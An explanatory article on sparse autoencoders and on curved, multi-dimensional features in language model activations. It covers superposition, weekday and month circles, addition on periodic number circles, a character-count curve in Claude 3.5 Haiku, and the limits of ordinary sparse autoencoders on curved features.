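# From sparse autoencoders to block and manifold features: representing curved structure in language model activations

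## Sparse autoencoders and the assumption of one direction per concept

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal states of a larger network, usually a language model, to split those states into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is a fixed direction multiplied by a number, and ideally each direction stands for one concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or French text. SAEs are the most widely used *featurizers*, methods that split a network's internal states into parts meant to correspond to concepts. Their design assumes that one direction is enough for each concept. Language models appear to store some concepts differently, with the days of the week around a circle and years along a curve. In 2025 and 2026, several groups responded with featurizers whose parts are planes, regions or curved surfaces instead of single directions.

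### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of $d$ numbers, the *activation*, where $d$ is often several thousand. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, these vectors form a running total called the *residual stream*. Each sublayer takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so an activation from the middle of the model is a sum of contributions from all earlier sublayers. Some contributions occupy only a small *subspace*, which is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region through the origin. *Talking Heads* traced a mechanism by which two language models pass features from earlier to later layers through such subspaces. One of these subspaces, in OpenAI's early model GPT-2, has three dimensions.

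How can one vector carry many concepts at once? According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, it does so by adding directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give each concept $i$ a direction $w_i$ and write the activation as the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $z_i$ with which its concept is present:

$$x = \sum_i z_i w_i .$$

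The strengths may depend on the text in a complicated way, but only the last step, from strengths to activation, has to be linear. The argument for expecting this is that networks consist mostly of linear maps, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in a single step.

A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model needs to represent far more concepts than that. Under the *superposition hypothesis*, networks represent concepts with almost perpendicular directions, and there can be vastly more than $d$ of these. A readout for one concept then also picks up a little of the others. This error, called interference, stays tolerable because few concepts are active on any one token.

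Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a small example in which two concepts, each either absent (0) or present (1), are stored in a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The function ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers the first concept and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ the second, except when both are present and cancel. If each concept is present independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^2$. The ReLU readout explains a share $1 - p/(1-p)$ of each concept's variance, which approaches 1 as the concepts become rarer, while a purely linear readout never explains more than half.

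Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, bound the number of dimensions needed to store $m$ concepts when at most $k$ are active at once. Roughly $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all $m$ linearly and read each one with a linear map, and nearly that many are necessary. The number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Concepts stored linearly don't have to be read linearly, and with a nonlinear decoder about $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice. These results describe what is possible and don't show how trained models use their dimensions.

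### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to run the sum backwards. From a large collection of activations alone, training has to find the directions and, for each activation, their strengths. The learned directions $D_1, \dots, D_c$ are the SAE's *atoms*. Together they form its dictionary, and $c$ is usually much larger than $d$. The list of strengths $z = (z_1, \dots, z_c)$ for one activation is its *code*. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained, the encoder and decoder are

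$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = a + \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i D_i .$$

The encoder compares the activation with a learned vector $e_i$ for each atom, adds a learned offset $b_i$, and returns a coefficient that is zero or positive. The decoder adds up the atoms in proportion to their coefficients, plus a constant vector $a$. Training minimizes the average over many activations of

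$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i \|D_i\| .$$

The first term measures how far the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is from the original. The second is an L1 penalty, proportional to the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. The penalty multiplies each coefficient by $\|D_i\|$, the length of its atom. Without this weighting, training could lower the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the atoms by the same factor.

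Templeton and colleagues applied this recipe to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million atoms. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the atoms were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

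Later variants mostly change how the code stays sparse. Shi and colleagues describe the main ones and the defects they address. The L1 penalty grows with the size of the coefficients, so it also shrinks the coefficients of atoms that should be active. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each activation. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a whole batch, which fixes the average number of active atoms but lets some tokens have more than others. JumpReLU gives each atom a learned threshold, below which its coefficient is zero, and penalizes the number of active atoms rather than the size of their coefficients. Matryoshka SAEs keep BatchTopK's selection but train the first few atoms, and successively larger sets that include them, to each reconstruct the activation without the rest of the dictionary. This keeps general concepts in the early atoms. In a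 test on the first letters of words in Google's model Gemma 2 2B, it cut the rate at which a specialized atom displaced a general one from 0.49 to 0.05, but reduced explained variance by two percentage points.

Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, combines JumpReLU with a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026). The target is 10 to 20 active atoms per token for its sparsest SAEs and 60 to 150 for its densest.

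All of these variants build an activation from separately scaled directions, but they find different concepts. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) showed in *Projecting Assumptions* that the encoder determines the shape of the region in which an atom can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, that region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. TopK suits concepts that differ in angle, but it assigns the same number of atoms to every activation, whether the concept behind it needs one dimension or five.

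### What one coefficient leaves out

A single coefficient is a good measure of degree. Templeton and colleagues found an atom whose strongest activations were nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. They were not certain whether the weaker values reflected lower confidence in the model, a related topic, or interference. Still, "more" and "less" make sense for such a concept.

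A single direction is a poor fit for the day of the week. Suppose that a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle centred on the origin, a simplified version of what *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024) reported for GPT-2 small. If Monday sits at angle 0 and the circle has radius 1, each day is a point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. An atom that points at Monday, with no offset, then has coefficient 1 on Monday and 0.62 on both Tuesday and Sunday. For the other four days the dot product is negative, so ReLU sets the coefficient to zero. A coefficient of 0.62 could therefore mean Tuesday, Sunday, or Monday at 62% of its usual strength, because the coefficient depends on both which day is represented and how strongly.

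Using more atoms removes the ambiguity but makes the circular structure harder to see. Because the coefficients cannot be negative, reaching every point on such a circle takes at least three atoms, and the loss does not group those three together. The SAE could also learn one atom per day, an arrangement known as *tiling*, in which different atoms cover different parts of a shape. This is geometrically easy because a straight line can separate any one corner of a heptagon from the others. But the resulting dictionary looks like a list of seven unrelated concepts. Only the angles between the atoms show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday, so someone who inspects the atoms one at a time will miss it.

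The seven days of the week may be seven separate but related features, in which case seven atoms is right, or they may be points on one continuous feature. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests a way to tell the difference. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" by a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous feature.

A circle of this kind refutes some versions of the linear representation hypothesis but not others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. Circles count against the strong form. Nothing counts against the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that a given feature is not one of those that are directions. Anthropic instead distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from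 the claim that they behave linearly, meaning that they add together and that scaling a feature changes its intensity. A circle is compatible with the second claim, because each point on it defines a ray from the origin. Moving outwards along a ray makes the feature more intense, and turning to another ray changes its meaning.

Lee and colleagues propose specifying the model, layer, data and feature before testing whether a linear map plus a constant predicts the feature closely enough. For the weekday circle, the result depends on how the feature is specified. Such a map can recover the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ perfectly, but not the angle $\theta$, which jumps back to zero between Sunday and Monday. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) therefore describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family". An ordinary SAE relies on the narrow version,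 in which features are one-dimensional. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial share of the literature uses the hypothesis to justify linear tools without testing it.

### Manifolds and the sum of points

In this literature, a *manifold* is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which the activations for one concept lie. This usage is looser than the mathematical one. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call it "partly convention" and "partly hope", because it is still unknown whether real activations meet the strict definition.

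Two numbers describe the size of such a shape. Its *intrinsic dimension* is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, and its *span dimension* is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. For the weekday circle these are 1 and 2: the angle identifies the day, but the circle does not fit on a line. For a sphere around the origin they are 2 and 3. The gap can be much wider. The curve $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, \cos 2\theta, \sin 2\theta)$ is a closed loop with intrinsic dimension 1 but span dimension 4. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, still expect small spans in trained networks, because concepts with large spans would have to share directions when active together, and would interfere.

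With these terms, the linear picture has a natural extension. Bhalla and colleagues name it the *additive mixture of manifolds*. There are many manifolds $\mathcal{M}_1, \dots, \mathcal{M}_n$ in activation space, one per concept, and each activation is a sum of points from the few that are active:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \qquad |S| \ll n .$$

$S$ is the set of active manifolds. The activation for "Tuesday" in a text about 1994 might be the sum of a point on the weekday circle, a point on a curve of years, and a multiple of a direction for news reports.

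The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a ray, $\mathcal{M}_i = \{t\,w_i : t \ge 0\}$. A point on the ray is $m_i = z_i w_i$ for some strength $z_i$, and the sum becomes $\sum_{i \in S} z_i w_i$, as before. Strictly, Bhalla and colleagues require manifolds of finite extent, so each ray stops at some maximum strength. For manifolds in general, superposition occurs when their span dimensions add up to more than $d$.

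The circle in this formula has a fixed radius, so a point on it can vary in position but not in strength. If a weekday can also be present more or less strongly, as Anthropic's account requires, the circle sweeps out a disc as it shrinks towards the origin. The intrinsic dimension then rises from 1 to 2, while the span dimension stays at 2.

Bhalla and colleagues adopt the formula as a concrete case in which they can define and measure manifold recovery, without asserting that networks obey it. Fel and colleagues likewise treat it as a hypothesis about the data. They use it to separate the problem of finding which manifolds are active from the problem of finding where on each one the activation lies. Sparsity helps with the first problem because few manifolds are active at once, but not with the second, because a point on a circle, for example, may need both of its coordinates.

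### Ways of recovering whole shapes

The smallest change is to keep the SAE and regroup its atoms after training. Bhalla and colleagues do this by looking at which atoms tend to be active together and which exclude each other. Block-sparse featurizers build the grouping in from the start. Their unit is a *block*, a small set of directions that switches on or off as a whole, with any combination of coordinates inside it. In an example from *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026), a whole colour circle can then count as one atom. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) also uses annotated objects during training to encourage each group to gather more of a single concept. Other methods do not use a flat subspace as their unit. Some divide activation space into regions, each with its own local coordinates, and others replace the linear encoder with a nonlinear function, such as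 the quadratic one in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025).

"Manifold sparse autoencoder" is a loose label for several SAE architectures whose unit is meant to be a curved shape, but what they learn differs considerably. A block-sparse featurizer learns the plane that contains the weekday circle, and the circle appears only when someone plots the coordinates inside the block. In the bilinear case, the pictured manifolds come from plots of the samples that most strongly activate a quadratic feature, and those in the paper's opening figure took about an hour to select.

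## Curved structures in language models and the dispute over what they are

Researchers have found circles and curves in the activations of several language models, and in a few cases they have shown that moving an activation along the shape changes the model's output. They disagree about whether such a shape is one feature with several dimensions, a family of related one-dimensional features, or an object that both descriptions fit equally well.

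### Days, months and years

The starting point was *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper that reported the weekday circle in GPT-2. Points that fill a plane are weak evidence for a two-dimensional feature, because two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature *irreducible* only if no rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as one direction per breed of dog. Real activations meet this definition only by degrees, so they scored each candidate on how close it came to splitting in either way.

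To find candidates, they grouped SAE atoms that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. They plotted the results along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, days, months and the years of the twentieth century each appeared in order around a circle. Days and months also did so in Mistral 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The leading component usually tracked intensity, so the shape resembled a cone with a circular cross-section. Out of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the combined score. The team could not tell whether the other high-scoring groups held multidimensional features that nobody had yet interpreted, or whether such features are rare.

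A plot shows only that someone can read a shape from the activations. Shi and colleagues place that kind of evidence near the bottom of a six-level scale of claims about a feature. Claims near the top need an intervention and a measured change in behaviour. Engels and colleagues attempted this with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, even though its activations contain circles.

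For the intervention, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components at the day or month token to a circle. They moved the point on the circle to another day's angle, set the rest of the activation to its average over all prompts, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the new day. In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the layer's whole activation with the one from a prompt naming the new day, so two dimensions were nearly enough to convey the day to later layers. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, a plane taken from the SAE atoms worked almost as well as one fitted directly to the activations, and it transferred much better to layer 6.

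The team also ran a test similar to Anthropic's "midnight on Tuesday" test. Plain weekday names sit at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. In layer 30 of Mistral 7B, however, "very early on Monday" moved towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. This favours one continuous feature, although the evidence is a plot, and no experiment checked whether the model uses these intermediate positions.

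### Addition on circles of numbers

These interventions changed the day at the input but did not show how the model counts forward from it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition first. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and only in later layers converts 14 to February. This differs from rotating around the weekday circle, which would be a natural method and is similar to what small networks trained only on modular arithmetic do.

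They located the addition by looking for small subspaces whose contents they could swap between prompts with a predictable effect on the answer. Just before the MLP of layer 18 (the sublayer made of neurons), they could swap the starting month, day or hour at the final token with more than 95% success. Just after the MLP, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests the model had by then combined the month with the number to be added. Yet they could not reliably fit a circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25. The month circle was present at the month's own token throughout, but apparently not where the addition took place.

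Swaps between different tasks gave the strongest evidence. When the researchers copied the relevant subspace from "6+8=" into a month question, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. The copied sums also distinguished 3 from 15, even though both correspond to March. Copying from month questions produced the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as matches. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, 63% of the copies produced the correct sum, so many of its errors arose in converting the sum to a month.

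The sum lies on circles whose periods follow the decimal system rather than the calendar. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at angle $2\pi n/T$, and linear probes recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from Goodfire, the interpretability company where part of the team works, goes through $6+8$ circle by circle. With period 2 the sum is $0+0=0$. With period 5 it is $1+3=4$, and with period 10 it is $6+8=14$, which wraps around to 4. These three results fit 4 and 24 as well as 14, so the tens digit has to come from the circles with longer periods. Feucht and colleagues traced the computation to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. The neurons fall into clusters that each write to the circle for one period.

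Probes trained only on plain addition could steer answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only after the team enlarged the circles to ten times their natural radius. Goodfire therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". Researchers already disagreed about the geometry of number representations. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) cites one earlier proposal that numbers lie on a base-10 circle and another that they lie on a line, both with limited causal results.

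Feucht and colleagues' finding limits what the weekday experiments established but does not overturn them. In the models that Engels and colleagues tested, the calendar circle supplies the day as an input to the computation. Llama 3.1 8B, at least, then does the arithmetic using other circles, so one cannot infer the algorithm that uses a concept from the concept's shape at one token.

### A curve that counts characters

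The most complete account of a model computing with a curve concerns predicting line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width, as source code, emails and court rulings often are. To predict the next break, a model needs the number of characters in the current line, the line width and the length of the next word, none of which is explicit in the input. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks with high probability.

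The team averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which traced a twisting, helix-like curve in that six-dimensional space. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a span dimension of about 6. A linear probe still explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so such a probe can succeed even when a quantity is represented along a curve.

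Training would favour such a contorted curve because it keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and all the vectors at a similar length, using only six dimensions. On a straight line, 150 evenly spaced counts would need either very long vectors for the high counts or gaps too small to distinguish from noise. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. The drawback of the curve is a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call *ringing*, in which the similarity of two counts' vectors falls below zero and then rises again as the counts move apart.

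The computation begins with attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head computes a query at the current token and a key at each earlier token, and gives more weight to tokens whose keys match the query. In the first layer, five heads do most of the counting. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then shifts its attention to more recent ones, so the weight on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens have passed. The head's output corresponds to that number times the average token length, about four characters, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, but the heads cover different ranges and their sum is curved. Heads in the second layer make the estimate more precise.

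The model represents the width of each line on a similar curve, at the line-break token that ends the line. *Boundary heads* compare the two curves by applying linear maps that rotate one against the other, so that each character count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match between query and key is then strongest when the line is nearly full. A one-dimensional count could not support this comparison, because linear maps could only stretch or shift it, and its product with the width would keep growing instead of peaking near the end of the line. One boundary head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the model has several with different offsets, which together distinguish all the values that matter.

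In the last step, the model compares the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the predicted next word. Late in the model, these two quantities are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces. When the model adds the two representations, a flat boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. On real data, that boundary ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen non-break 91% of the time.

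Interventions support the account. Replacing the current count's position in the six-dimensional subspace with that of a different count changed where the model broke the line, and deleting the subspace noticeably worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. The team also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting the string "@@" into ordinary prose, which disrupted the predicted break. Some of the counting heads attend to this string, which marks positions in listings of code changes. The account does not yet explain how the model settles on one width after several lines of slightly different lengths.

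### Why concepts bend

Other concepts have similar shapes. Bhalla and colleagues inserted different ages, temperatures, days and colours into fixed sentence templates and plotted the activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each concept formed a smooth structure with similar values close together. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around a circle and lightness as the other coordinate. Moving an activation from one value towards the next changed the output smoothly. Bhalla and colleagues call such manifolds "ubiquitous", but they chose concepts that vary continuously, so their results don't show what share of a model's features have this form. Engels and colleagues searched without a preset list of concepts and found only a handful of such structures.

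One explanation lies in the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$, $x_i$ its position on the calendar and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ appear close together. Then, approximately,

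$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j \, C(|x_i - x_j|),$$

where $C$ depends only on the distance, measured the short way around the year. They call this *translation symmetry*, because shifting both months by the same amount changes nothing.

Word embedding models such as word2vec learn one vector per word from co-occurrence alone. Their training amounts to finding the leading eigenvectors of a normalized co-occurrence matrix. For a cycle of evenly spaced words, translation symmetry makes every row of the relevant part of that matrix a shifted copy of the row above, and the eigenvectors of such a matrix are sines and cosines. If the entries of the normalized matrix fall off exponentially with distance, over a range $\sigma$, and $x$ runs from $-1$ to $1$ around the year, the vector for a month is, up to a common factor and for many words on the cycle,

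$$\bigl(a_1\cos \pi x,\; a_1\sin \pi x,\; a_2\cos 2\pi x,\; a_2\sin 2\pi x,\; \dots\bigr), \qquad a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2 n^2}} .$$

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle. Later pairs add ripples, which get smaller as $n$ grows. With $\sigma = 1$, for example, the second pair has about half the amplitude of the first. Historical years do not wrap around, so the same reasoning gives an open, rippled curve for them.

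Ripples of this kind do appear in language models. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, plotted Mistral 7B's representations of days and months in three dimensions instead of two, and the apparent circles rose and fell along the third dimension. They explain the ripples by what later layers can read from them. If a concept lies on a simple arc, a linear map can read its position and little else, but each further dimension lets later layers read another function of the position, such as its square. They also assume that the cosine similarity of two nearby representations falls in a regular way with the distance between the values they represent, which implies that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept. For years in GPT-2 small, order along the curve matched calendar order with a rank correlation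 above 0.99.

The explanation from text statistics does not require a model to compute with the circle. Word2vec learns a month circle without ever doing calendar arithmetic, so a circle alone is not evidence that a model computes with it. The circle also reflects how months co-occur with many other words. When Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the matrix for English Wikipedia, the months still formed a circle in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. They left out "May" because it is also a verb. Words such as "ski" appear more often near "December" than near "August", and there are enough such seasonal words to recover the time of year from them alone.

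The proofs cover only word embeddings, although the predicted curves closely match the activations of large language models. The theory does not explain how the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer when the context makes clear that "May" is a month.

### One feature or twelve?

If text statistics alone can produce the circle, the months might still be twelve separate features arranged in a ring. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, built an example in which each month is a separate feature by design. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each short stretch of Wikipedia text as a list of zeros and ones, and trained an autoencoder to compress each list to 1,000 numbers and restore it. Each month is one entry in the list and has one direction in the compressed space. The twelve directions form a circle in calendar order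 when plotted along their two leading principal components.

Interference, which the standard account of superposition treats as noise, can help when features are correlated. The direction for "December" overlaps with the one for "Christmas", so seeing one raises the estimate of the other, which is usually right. In a smaller experiment, an autoencoder with a ReLU represented twelve artificial features whose correlations run in a cycle. It arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, in opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and in mutually perpendicular directions when it had twelve. In the Wikipedia model, the months overlapped, but a linear decoder still recovered them individually with a variance explained of 0.98. A two-dimensional plot that shows a circle can therefore leave out many other usable dimensions.

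Prieto and colleagues distinguish these *presence-coding* features, which record whether something is there, from *value-coding* features, which record a quantity such as an angle or a coordinate. They trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another. No two cities occurred together more often than chance, so correlations could not have produced any structure. The network still learned a map, and a linear probe on it explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of unseen cities. Accuracy was 93% when they replaced everything outside the map's two dimensions with its average, and 22% when they removed the map. They suggest checking whether a shape mirrors patterns of co-occurrence. If it does, it may consist of separate features in superposition. If the shape appears without such patterns, the network has probably learned a value.

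This test is hard to apply to months in real text. Months co-occur in a cyclic pattern, as both accounts would predict. Even if months did not co-occur directly, that would not prove that a model encodes a value, since Karkada and colleagues obtained the circle from seasonal words alone.

Measuring the shape more carefully does not settle the matter either. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare several candidate shapes on the same activations. Each candidate specifies the distance $d_{ij}$ that should separate two labelled examples. For dates on a line it is the difference between them, for a circle it is the length of the chord, and for clusters it is 0 within a group and 1 between groups. The method then finds the linear projection $W$ whose distances fit best, and scores it on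 held-out examples by its *stress*:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\bigl(\|W(x_i - x_j)\| - d_{ij}\bigr)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2} .$$

In three models with two to three billion parameters, a circle had the lowest stress, meaning the best fit, when the question was which of three dated events came first. Clusters fitted best when the question was who had been born in a given season. Because the question follows the dates in the prompt, any reshaping must happen at tokens after the dates. Adding noise to the fitted subspaces made the answers worse, while equal noise in random subspaces had almost no effect.

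Tiblias and colleagues warn that rival shapes often get similar scores, and they use repeated statistical tests to distinguish them. Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests one reason the scores are close. A rippled curve contains a circle in some of its dimensions, but a linear probe can also recover position along the curve, so both a circle and a line can fit. Stress also measures only how well a shape fits, not whether it is made of one feature or several, so twelve separate features arranged in a ring would score well as a circle.

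Gurnee and colleagues argue that discrete features and a curve are both valid descriptions. Their dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained ten features for the character count, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, with about two active at any count. The count can be interpolated from the strengths of the active features, so the ten features and the single curve describe the same activations apart from reconstruction error. However, explanations using discrete features are longer. A boundary head's operation is one rotation of the curve, but describing it with discrete features requires a table of interactions between every count feature and every width feature. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax". They also report that their early attempts without discrete features failed because they were probing for the wrong quantities. The curve was easy to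 study only because they could label every token with its exact count, which is impossible for most concepts.

An older candidate for the unit is the individual neuron. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, cite studies that found neurons specialized for punctuation, number agreement or particular programming languages. Superposition is usually taken to mean that neurons mix unrelated concepts and only other directions are meaningful. But some transformer operations, and the common training algorithm Adam, act on each coordinate separately, which may encourage features to line up with the coordinates. The team tested for this in the hidden states of 12 models. If a model's coordinates were arbitrary, rotating them at random would not change how well individual coordinates match those of another model. Random rotation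 worsened the match in all 12 comparisons, but the average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, and the best possible rotation gave a better match than the original coordinates. The coordinates therefore carry some of the meaning, but far from all of it.

Intervening between two known values could help decide whether a structure is one continuous feature or several discrete ones. For example, one could move an activation halfway from Tuesday to Wednesday and ask the model a question whose answer depends on the hour. Later layers should respond as they do to late Tuesday night if the week is one continuous feature, or as they do to weak evidence for each of the two days if it is seven features. Engels and colleagues moved Mistral's activation across a grid of points inside and around the circle, but they recorded only the top answer at each point, which changed with the angle, as both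 accounts predict. Another test is to add the vectors for January and July. On a plain circle they cancel, but if the months are separate features with enough dimensions, like those in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder, both remain readable.

No such experiment could refute Gurnee and colleagues' view, because their two descriptions predict the same activations. The choice between them depends on which is shorter or more useful. The case for neurons can be tested. If it is right, deleting a few neurons should disable one step of a computation and leave the others intact, and no rotated set of directions should isolate that step as cleanly. A natural place to test this is the addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, where clusters of neurons appear to do the adding while circles in the residual stream hold the result. Neurons could therefore be the right units for describing the computation, and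 circles for describing its output.

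## What ordinary sparse autoencoders do to a curved feature

The number of atoms that an SAE needs for a circle depends on how many may be active at once. Take a circle of radius 1 around the origin, with $N$ atoms of length 1 at equal distances around it, and allow only one active atom, with a coefficient of zero or more. The hardest points to reconstruct lie halfway between two atoms, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each. The best reconstruction there is the nearest atom scaled by $\cos(\pi/N)$, which leaves an error of

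$$\sin(\pi/N).$$

The worst error is 0.38 with 8 atoms and 0.13 with 24, and getting it below 0.1 takes 32. Halving the error takes about twice as many atoms, and no finite number brings it to zero.

If two atoms can be active at once, four atoms are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. They point to 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the two nearest to a point supply its horizontal and vertical coordinates. The atoms come in opposite pairs because coefficients cannot be negative. Three atoms 120° apart could also reconstruct every point using two atoms at a time, but a linear map followed by ReLU cannot compute the required coefficients.

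### Higher dimensions and the L1 penalty

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, extend this calculation to features with more dimensions. Let $q$ be a feature's span dimension, $r$ the length of its activations, and $k$ the number of atoms that may be active on it at once. If $k$ is at least $q$, then $q$ atoms reconstruct the feature exactly. If $k$ is smaller, keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ everywhere takes at least

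$$N \ge C\left(\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(q-k)/k}$$

atoms, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. Dalili and Mahdavi allow negative coefficients, so each atom covers two opposite directions and a circle needs half as many as above. The rate of growth is the same.

The proof compares areas on a sphere. The points within $\varepsilon$ of the span of $k$ atoms form a thin band with area proportional to $(\varepsilon/r)^{q-k}$. The bands must together cover the feature, and their number grows no faster than $N^k$. For a feature with four dimensions, cutting the error to a tenth multiplies the lower bound on $N$ by 1,000 if one atom may be active, 10 if two may, and about 2 if three may, while with four active atoms the error is zero.

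The bound assumes that the feature fills at least a small patch of the sphere in its subspace. Thin curves, such as the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku, don't meet this assumption. Covering a curve with one active atom at a time takes a number of atoms proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, regardless of how many dimensions the curve spans.

Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to tokens with noise and several active features, but $k$ then counts all the active atoms on a token. SAEs for language models usually allow dozens or hundreds, far more than are needed to represent a circle. The bound therefore matters only when competition between features leaves one with fewer active atoms than it has dimensions.

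They created this situation with synthetic activations, each a sum of four out of 256 features in a space of 768 dimensions. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions, and the TopK SAEs had 4,096 atoms. With 64 active atoms per input, about 8 atoms accounted for most of a four-dimensional feature and about 32 for a sixteen-dimensional one, which is two per dimension, as in the four-atom circle. With 32 active atoms, the count stayed at about 8 for four-dimensional features but rose to 647 for sixteen-dimensional ones, and the variance explained within the sixteen-dimensional subspaces fell from 93% to 47%.

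The L1 penalty favours extra atoms, so even a generous budget does not guarantee a compact solution. On the circle, perpendicular atoms reconstruct a point at 45° with two coefficients of 0.71, for a total of 1.41, while an atom at 45° needs a coefficient of only 1. More generally, suppose the loss is half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With $q$ perpendicular atoms, the penalty shrinks every active coefficient by $\lambda$ and leaves an error of $\lambda$ along each atom. A new atom along their diagonal has a dot product of $\lambda\sqrt{q}$ with that error. This exceeds the penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of coefficient, so giving the new atom a small positive coefficient lowers the loss.

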